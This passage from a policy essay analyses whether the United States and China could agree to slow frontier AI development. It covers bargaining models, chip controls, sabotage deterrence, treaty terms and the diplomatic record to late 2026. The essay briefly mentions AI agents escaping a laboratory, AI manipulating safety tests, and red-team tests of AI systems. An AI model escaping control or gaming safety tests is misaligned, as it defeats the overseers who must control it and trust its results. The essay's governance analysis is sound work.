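Two years earlier, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a more ambitious alliance. This "entente", a coalition of democracies, would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

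Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacked this plan the same month. He argued that nobody knew how to control AI smarter than people or was likely to find out in time. He called the race to build it a suicide race because both sides would lose if either one finished, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wanted the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest, and to keep building AI tools that met those standards.

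Tegmark's criticism is decisive if a loss of control is very likely, but much weaker if careful developers can keep the danger low, as Amodei believes. It applies less to Amodei's newer plan, in which the democracies would slow down by up to the length of their lead, though that plan still depends on holding China back. Bauschard points out a tension in the plan, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it.

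Such a coalition might make a later agreement with China harder. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei's stress on hostility to China over cooperation creates the danger he wants to avoid. It bases this criticism on the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself look like aggression to others and lead them to arm. Chip restrictions also give China a reason to build its own equipment. If it succeeds, the allies will lose their leverage, and inspectors will have many more factories to watch. The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent. Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb, kept it from the Soviet Union, and then failed to agree with Moscow on controlling it.

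Pressure from an alliance doesn't rule out agreement with a rival, as a more encouraging example from the Cold War shows. In 1979 NATO, the Western military alliance, decided to put new American missiles in Europe from 1983 and at the same time offered to negotiate limits on such missiles. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived, but it signed the INF Treaty in 1987. NATO's pressure may have helped, though Gorbachev's rise to power mattered at least as much.

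NATO could offer to give up the missiles it was threatening to deploy, but Amodei's coalition has less to trade. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which Beijing most wants removed. China would have to accept a slowdown for its own safety or in return for something else.

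## Terms that both the leader and the follower could accept

Premise 4 is that no terms suit both the leader and the follower. The United States is three to nine months ahead in models and has perhaps seven to nine times China's compute. A freeze would preserve both advantages, so China would be agreeing to stay second. Limits that let China catch up would end the lead that Trump says he wants to keep.

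Countries with opposed interests can still make bargains. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is costly, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. The same reasoning applies to a race that could end in catastrophe. Suppose a dominant position in AI is worth 10, and an agreement could divide that value in any proportion without risk. A race has a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each country 30, and otherwise the winner takes everything. A country that gives itself a chance w of winning then values the race at

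0.95 × 10w − 0.05 × 30 = 9.5w − 1.5

and should refuse any deal worth less than that.

| What each side believes | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Left over from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the US an 80% chance | 6.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| The US gives itself 90%, China gives itself 50% | 7.05 | 3.25 | −0.3 |
| The US gives itself 90%, China gives itself 30% | 7.05 | 1.35 | 1.6 |

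Both countries could accept many different deals if they agreed about the odds of winning the race, but when both are overconfident, their combined demands exceed what there is to divide. A deal would become possible again if China became less confident or if both countries feared AI more. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, their combined demands would be only 6.6, even if they were still overconfident.

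So premise 4 is false as a general rule, but a bargain can still fail. A lead in AI is harder to divide than money, and a country that grows stronger under an agreement may later demand better terms, whatever it promised at the start.

### How Beijing read the September proposals

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to seek coordination with China and keep restricting China's access to chips. He predicted that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a Chinese newspaper report, quotes this prediction.

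*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". But the ministry may not have been responding to the essay. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports a similar charge, that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry", as part of the ministry's answer to American complaints about distillation. The foreign ministry did respond to Amodei. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI and that all parties should work together, but he didn't say whether China would accept a slower pace.

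Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. A Fudan University researcher objected that safety tests and audits would slow latecomers more than the leading companies. He was speaking to the state-run Global Times, whose article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic was still committing more than $100 billion to computing power while asking everyone to slow down.

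Global Times chooses experts who agree with it, so these interviews are weak evidence of what Chinese officials would accept in private. But the complaint describes the essay fairly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, made much the same point to the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it the best chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

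Another, older suspicion is that arms control helps the stronger side win. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing who, when reminded that the superpowers had slowly learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons, replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but a Chinese negotiator who believes it contributed will want terms that leave China stronger in ten years, as well as safer.

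### Whether chip controls help or hurt

People who see export controls as leverage argue that a country has more reason to stop a race it expects to lose, so the United States should relax its controls only as part of a deal. Lifting them first would give away the best thing it has to offer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a related argument from Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls, that the United States can safely slow its own development only if it slows China down at the same time.

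Critics think the controls destroy trust and push China to do without American chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Liu and Lee (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Strategic Stalemates* and add that chips and models with commercial uses don't qualify for the security exception in world trade rules. China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers need, so it has leverage too.

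The United States also can't use its export controls to push Beijing into an agreement that Washington isn't offering, however much the controls hurt. It introduced them in 2022 to hold China back, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

A new American rule has made this argument more urgent. Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips in data centres outside China because they couldn't legally import them. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced restrictions on such rentals to companies headquartered in China (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where chips are at high risk of being diverted, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A week later the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company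 under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

Compute was already scarce in China. In November DeepSeek reportedly limited how much non-paying customers could use its service and cut off long conversations. This suggests the rule could hurt, though it doesn't show how much of the shortage the rule caused.

Rhodium Group estimates how two American policies would change the compute gap, the ratio of the compute the United States has to the compute Chinese companies can use.

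| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips to China through big American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce all controls strictly and stop H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement leaves China further behind in every column. But if critics are right that strict controls would make China's chip production grow quickly, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict controls with fast growth and rentals with slow growth. The gap is fivefold in both cases, so the controls would have gained the United States nothing by 2030, although they would have made the gap much larger in 2027. In that case, American leverage is greatest in the next year or two, and a government that wants to trade it for something should start soon.

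These estimates depend on the United States being able to enforce its rules. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. A threat to cut off China's supply is weak while so many restricted chips still reach it.

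Renting compute to Chinese companies is easier to reverse than selling them chips, though neither camp makes much of this. Washington can't take back a chip that a Chinese company owns, but an American cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. A deal could therefore begin with rented compute that China can use only while it complies. Beijing would probably see this as another form of dependence, so it might accept rentals only as a first step towards buying chips.

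### Trading throttling for pacing

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes a way to use this leverage. Salib and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, believe China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to hold back China's AI development, and should use that threat to get a deal in which both countries slow down.

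The threat works only if the deal offers China something better than second place. If China will be second whether or not it signs, it may as well keep racing and hope for a breakthrough. It has a strong reason to sign if it can reach rough equality by signing and would fall far behind by refusing.

A year and a half earlier, the same two scholars had argued for cooperation without threats. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) responded to the view that a strong new Chinese model meant the United States had to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent has all ten miles to go. If both are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race.

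They also considered the objection that rewards may grow faster than the lead itself. Being 5 per cent better might bring a 5 per cent advantage, while being 10 per cent better brings 20 per cent. But then extra effort is worth more the further ahead a country already is, so two countries that are nearly level should again prefer a truce.

This is a problem for the newer proposal. By the logic of the footrace, throttling China moves the United States closer to the finishing line, where it has less reason to stop. In the bargaining example, if the United States' real chance of winning rose from 80 to 95 per cent, the least it should accept would rise from 6.1 to about 7.5. Throttling therefore makes China more willing to strike a deal but the United States less willing. If the two already agreed about the odds, throttling would improve the American share without making an agreement more likely.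 It helps most when China is overconfident, and it is safest as a threat the United States never has to carry out in full.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, opposes this kind of trade. She wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest because "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Thorbecke's advice suits the modest exchange of information she has in mind, but it is less useful for a slowdown, which would require sacrifices from both countries and might need compensation unrelated to safety.

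### Holding back for fear of sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction, a deterrence plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, could restrain both countries without any agreed terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state would see a rival's bid for dominance through AI as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage the project before it could succeed. The sabotage might start with spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from bidding for dominance. The paper recommends that governments make this standoff more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing.

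The ability to stop the leader's project would give the follower bargaining power it otherwise lacks. If China could reliably stop an American project, the United States would gain less from racing and have more reason to accept a deal that let China catch up.

The threat of sabotage is less reliable than the nuclear threat it is modelled on. A government can see a missile launch, but AI improves gradually in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, so nobody knows which training run to attack. Sabotage may also only delay development, because developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere. If China were seven months behind and each successful attack delayed the United States by two months, China would need four attacks to catch up, and the United States would be better prepared after the first.

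Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to strike back, so a country unsure what its rival is doing can wait. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat is to strike first, and waiting may mean losing the chance. That makes a false alarm much more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman count the prospect of such attacks on data centres among the main dangers of a race. The threat also may not be mutual, since British and American tests found a leading Chinese model far behind American ones at cyberattacks.

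Fear of sabotage probably gives both governments some reason to avoid an open bid for dominance, but it gives them little reason to avoid the gradual competition in which a company might accidentally lose control of its AI.

### Comparing the possible terms

Negotiators could set many kinds of limits, and each has a different effect on the American lead.

| Terms | What happens to the lead | Who has more reason to object |
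|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | It stays as it is | China |
| Same speed limit for both | It takes longer to close | China |
| Same ceiling for both | It disappears once both reach the ceiling | United States |
| Ceilings that let China approach | It shrinks on a schedule | United States |
| Shared benefits | It remains but matters less | China, if the US can cut off its share |
| Joint project | It disappears within the project | United States |
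| Bans on narrow uses | Almost nothing | Neither |
| Shared warning signs and agreed brakes | It shrinks if the leader has to brake first | United States |

Equal limits would let China catch up if they capped how capable models can become, rather than how fast they improve. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries halve their pace. China still has the same amount of progress to make up, but it now needs 14 months to reach the present American level, so Chinese analysts have a point when they say that pacing can preserve the leader's position. Now suppose instead that both countries may go at full speed up to a ceiling one year beyond today's American models. The United States reaches the ceiling in 12 months, and China draws level when it gets there in 19.

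The United States would give up less under such a ceiling than it might seem, because it would keep its advantage in compute, which Parrack considers more important than its lead in research. If the ceiling applied to models but not to the chips that run them, China could match American models, but the United States could still run them at a larger scale. China might accept that for a few years if it expected its own chip industry to grow.

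A treaty can also set unequal ceilings on the pace of development, so that the follower narrows the gap without closing it at once. If the United States moved at half its present pace and China at three-quarters, a seven-month gap would shrink to three months after 16 months, and both could then move at the same speed. The United States would keep a small lead and would have slowed the most dangerous development in both countries, though some people in Washington would object that the treaty rewards China for agreeing by helping it catch up.

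The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for unequal limits. It restricted the size and number of warships, and allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. The treaty held for more than a decade, but in 1934 Japan, which had come to resent its lower limit, gave notice that it would leave. A follower may accept a lower limit for a time but is unlikely to accept it permanently.

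**Shared benefits.** The leader could keep its lead and share the benefits, for instance by guaranteeing access to new medicines or to American models. This would partly address the concern of Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, who wrote that everyone should have the most advanced AI "in an open and cheap way" (Zhang's translation). It would not satisfy a government that fears depending on the leader. China also has something to share, since its models account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Global Times. If both sides supplied something, the arrangement would be harder for either to cut off.

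In their 2025 article, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory run by one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. Both countries would receive the most powerful AI at the same time, so neither would be tempted to attack while it was ahead or because it feared falling behind. Inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone had a better model than the joint laboratory, not learn about every model in either country.

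The laboratory is the most complete answer to the bargaining problem, but probably the least likely to be built. Like the international authority in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, it would require the leader to hand over its advantage before anyone knew whether the arrangement worked. It would also have to stay at the frontier, so either it would have to keep developing more dangerous AI or the two governments would have to hold back every other laboratory. Finke adds that a successful global project could become powerful compared with the countries that created it.

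**Narrow bans.** A ban on using AI to make biological weapons avoids nearly all of these difficulties because neither country wants an AI lead for that purpose. The two governments agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that this agreement is no template for harder ones, because China is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development. Narrow bans are easy to agree on because they cover only uses in which neither country is seeking a lead, so they wouldn't slow the race.

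### Agreeing on when to brake

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests a way around the argument about speed. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development each would slow or pause if they appeared. The signs might include AI doing much more AI research by itself, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate safety tests, a sharp improvement in biological or cyber capabilities, or an unusual rise in chip use. Developers would have to slow or pause before they reached the dangerous capability, and only if safeguards were falling behind.

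Wagman expects the two governments to agree only that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe. They wouldn't have to share values or accept a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. She doesn't expect perfect verification, and thinks it is enough to make cheating risky and harmful to the side that cheats. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, likewise argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not trust.

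The proposal also suits two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is. A government that considers the danger remote should expect to slow down rarely, so it gives up little by signing, but it will already have promised to act if signs of danger do appear.

The weakness of this proposal is that the leader will usually be the first to see the signs that trigger a pause. If the United States had to stop for six months while China continued, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. American companies would then have a reason to argue that a sign hadn't appeared, or that their safeguards were good enough. China would have a reason to argue the opposite, at least until its own models reached the same point. Both countries therefore need to be able to measure the signs, and rising chip use is easier to measure than whether safeguards are keeping up. The agreement could also limit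 the follower's progress during the leader's pause, for instance by letting it close only half the gap. That would bring back some of the bargaining over speed that Wagman hopes to avoid, but the bargaining would cover a few months at a time instead of the whole future of the technology.

### How an agreement should end

A follower will want to know whether it is accepting a lower position for a few years or for good, and a leader will want to know when it can use its advantages again. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending once its purpose had been achieved. Their exit provisions mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

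He judges possible conditions for loosening a limit by four standards. The most important is accuracy, meaning the condition is met only when the danger has fallen. The others are how much sovereignty the condition leaves to governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

These standards conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed date has arrived, but the date isn't tied to the level of danger, and developers might spend the last months preparing to speed up development once it passes. A period without AI accidents would be reassuring, but someone who wanted the agreement to continue could cause an accident on purpose, and a good record with limited models doesn't prove that stronger ones would be safe. A council of experts could make a better judgement, if the governments would accept it.

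Technical tests can be unreliable as conditions for loosening a limit. Finke describes an experiment in which people tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. No tester managed all ten in about 3,000 hours of work. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have loosened the limit too soon.

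Finke therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The member governments would then vote on the conditions, because he expects some governments to worry more than others and doesn't want the organisation to impose rules that are too lax or too strict. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

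An expiry date would favour whichever country is readier to race, because the limits would end unless there was consent to extend them. Today that country would be the United States, which has several times China's compute. China might therefore ask for limits that continue until both sides agree to lift them, while the United States would prefer an expiry date. Finke's idea of raising the ceiling in steps is a reasonable compromise, since neither country could turn a larger stock of chips into a sudden lead.

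Five years is also a long time to maintain an agreement. In Gan's model, with a compute gap like today's, monitoring could become too expensive within the first year. A five-year agreement would probably need to limit new chips as well as training, or else need much cheaper monitoring.

Finke would require a country to give four months' notice before leaving, which is fairly short. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods. He would remove the right to leave if every country capable of frontier AI had joined. This might make the agreement last longer, but it would make a cautious government less willing to sign. Monitoring would have to continue during the notice period, and preparing to restart before giving notice would have to count as a violation. Otherwise a government could wait to announce its departure until it was ready to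 race, as the Soviet Union probably did in 1961.

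## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

Anyone who accepts all five premises should expect the United States and China to talk about AI without ever limiting it. To judge the diplomatic record up to early December 2026, we sort it into four kinds of commitment. The weakest is an agreement to talk. Another is notification, a promise to warn the other side when something goes wrong. There are also rules on use, which restrict what a government may do with the AI it has, and limits on development, which restrict what anyone may build and are the only kind that would amount to a slowdown.

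### Before 2026

In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The two sides seem to have expected different meetings. Washington sent technology specialists, led by Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who has since moved to Anthropic. Beijing sent diplomats under Yang Tao, who handled relations with North America. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round of talks.

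The rest of 2024 went slightly better. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, though neither resolution was binding. In September, China declined to endorse a document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. Two months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment but didn't include any way of checking it. It was a rule on how AI is used, and probably the easiest one to agree on, since neither country had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine.

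In July 2025 the two governments published rival AI plans three days apart, and neither plan offered the other side a limit on development. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, contained more than 90 measures for staying ahead and aimed, among other things, to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, then proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would coordinate rules for AI and help poorer countries gain access to it.

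Xi spoke at the launch of the new organisation in 2026. His call for openness got most of the attention, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but he also said that AI must always remain under human control. Those aims are hard to combine if openness means open weights. Some experts took the remark about control as a hint that Beijing might one day restrict Chinese open models.

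### Two refusals and a summit

In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments rejected a slowdown. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Six days later Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, and that the country needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Forlini reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" on the same day. Altman had suggested that the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

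Bessent's reason is a one-sentence version of premise 5, and it depends on a guess about China. American officials made a similar guess about Stalin and the test ban in 1952. A week before the summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem.

Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for talks. Both sides would have to distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States would have to prove that its rules also bind American companies, which should submit to outside audits. The post also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. That is vague, and a broadcaster can't negotiate for a government, but it comes closer to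 a limit on development than anything in the official statements.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has met most of the second condition. After an executive order in June, the Trump administration created what the think tank calls a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. The government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so in the United States it restricts American developers more than Chinese ones. The auditors that the companies promised to hire by 31 December should help too. But Beijing can't confirm much of this while the rules remain secret.

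The Trump administration has been willing to delay the release of powerful models in the US but has refused to discuss limits with other countries. The delays apply only to release, so a company can keep training a model that it isn't yet allowed to sell.

The two governments' delegations discussed AI during their trade consultations on the weekend before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On the day he received Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His statement was at best half true. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House that day, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs.

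It is unusual for the follower, China, to ask for safeguards while the leader, the United States, resists them. Xi's public position makes it harder to blame the lack of an agreement on Beijing alone, though he may have taken it because general rules would burden China less, or because he could safely ask for something he knew Trump would refuse.

### What the September summit produced

At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not issue a joint text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official versions, which are nearly identical apart from the dialogue's name and the timing of the next exchange. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's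 State Council called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November 2026".

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's American title doesn't limit the talks to machines that surpass the best humans. The White House said China had agreed to the term. Beijing said it "respects" Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but kept writing "AI". The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same conversation differently, which matters more for military AI.

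The Center for American Progress had suggested five results for the September talks, so we can compare its list with the outcome.

| Suggested result | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed, without details |
| A definition of a genuine security threat from AI | None announced |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date | A regular dialogue with a date, but no stated mandate on pacing |
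| A declaration that safety research should be public | None announced |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | Separate texts about "risks and benefits" |

The AI safety channel and the dialogue are still worth having. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who think the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

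The channel is a means of notification. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory, as OpenAI's did in the summer, and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might reasonably mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A prompt message could prevent that mistake, provided that the Americans knew what their agents had done and Beijing believed them.

The governments haven't said which incidents would qualify, as Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Nearly two months later, they still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A direct line also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American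 counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country.

Chinese officials have since spoken of the dialogue more warmly than American ones. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called it an "important pathway". According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to use it well and to prevent the misuse of AI together. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he went further in October, telling two American visitors that the countries had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI jointly and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

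On 10 November, Bessent described a narrower purpose, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests would help with a later agreement, because the two countries can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability unless they measure it the same way.

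### Shenzhen, and two accounts of it

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Trump told NBC that they both thought at least minimal guardrails would be good, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimal" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, a position compatible with guardrails only if they are very weak. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both remarks.

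Bessent was more definite the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He counted this among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying the agreement covers "major military actions" and the launch of any "major military operation".

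A rule about every military decision would apply to a drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle, while a rule about major operations might be satisfied once a general had approved the battle, whatever the drones did afterwards. Bessent also didn't say what it means for a human to be "involved", which could range from checking each strike to pressing a button at the start.

China's official account doesn't mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That is consistent with what Bessent said but promises much less. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how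 the agreement would work.

The Lima commitment of 2024 was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen commitment, we should treat it as an American report of a conversation. The Chinese may have left it out because they consider it covered by "human control", or because Xi agreed to less than Bessent thought.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. The talks were still due on 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there, so either government could count their conversation as the promised exchange. But a few minutes between presidents would be a poor substitute for a dialogue meant to exchange technical information, and neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's describes a separate session at which officials compared tests or settled how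 the incident channel would work.

Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This fits the prediction that rules on use are possible during a race.

### Efforts by other countries

Other governments have tried to bring the two countries into wider agreements, so far with little success. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. They include two of the three leading American developers, but no government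 that could compel those developers to act. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to pursue it. Washington is likely to be harder to persuade than Beijing. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China usually prefers to work through the UN, where it can count on support from many developing countries.

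### Which commitments are still empty

| Kind of commitment | Between Washington and Beijing | Wider efforts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Geneva in 2024, the AI dialogue since September 2026 | Bletchley Declaration, UN appeal | A public record of what the dialogue has done |
| Notification | The incident channel | Shared alerts under the Paris Call | A definition of an incident, and named people to contact |
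| Rules on use | Human control of nuclear weapons, and of major military operations by the American account | None that binds both countries | Chinese confirmation of the second rule, and a way to check either |
| Limits on development | None | None | Everything |

The last row is the one that matters for a slowdown, and it is empty. The other rows have gained a few entries. Before 2024 the two governments had no bilateral talks on AI and no bilateral rule on its use, and before September 2026 they had no agreement to warn each other.

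Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the decision to hold regular talks. If Mozilla's recent figure of one doubling every 5.5 months held throughout, the length of task that the best models can complete would have grown about 34-fold in that time. An agreement may therefore be out of date by the time officials finish negotiating it.

In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that a prisoner's dilemma keeps both countries from slowing down, and that governments should concentrate on where they can agree. Each country has a selfish interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and other countries, and neither would have to trust the other or share its best models to do so. Zhang and Du are probably right about incidents, but whether they are right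 about a slowdown depends on how dangerous both governments think the race is.

### How Beijing sees the danger

Beijing has sent mixed signals about whether it fears losing control of AI. Xi has called for human control at the White House, in Shenzhen and at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization. When a Chinese leader repeats a phrase, officials are usually expected to take it seriously. But "human control" could mean anything from censoring chatbots to preventing a machine takeover. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers also use "loss of control" in many different senses.

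In November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal of theory, warned that AI could threaten human survival. More hopeful observers think the party is preparing its officials for stricter rules or serious talks with Washington, since its journal would be an odd place for an idea that the leadership considered foolish. Others think the article only adds a dramatic phrase to Beijing's long-standing call for global governance. Either way, the article is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese officials regard all such warnings as an American trick. But a government can sincerely fear a technology and still race to build it, as the US government did with the atomic bomb in 1942.

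Beijing's treatment of its own companies would be a better test. If it delayed a strong Chinese model because of the risk of losing control, or stopped a laboratory from publishing weights, it would be giving something up to act on its stated belief.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing has a self-interested reason to worry about a rogue AI, which could cause chaos across China and threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The think tank believes that the party feels able to control Chinese laboratories and is more afraid of an American one releasing a model in a hurry. If so, Beijing would want a warning channel, information about American safety practices, and a slowdown by American companies. It would have less reason to slow down its own companies, because it doesn't think they are the source of the danger.

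Bessent describes Chinese models as the dangerous ones, and Beijing may feel the same about American models. As in the earlier worked example, both governments can keep racing just because each trusts its own developers more than its rival's.

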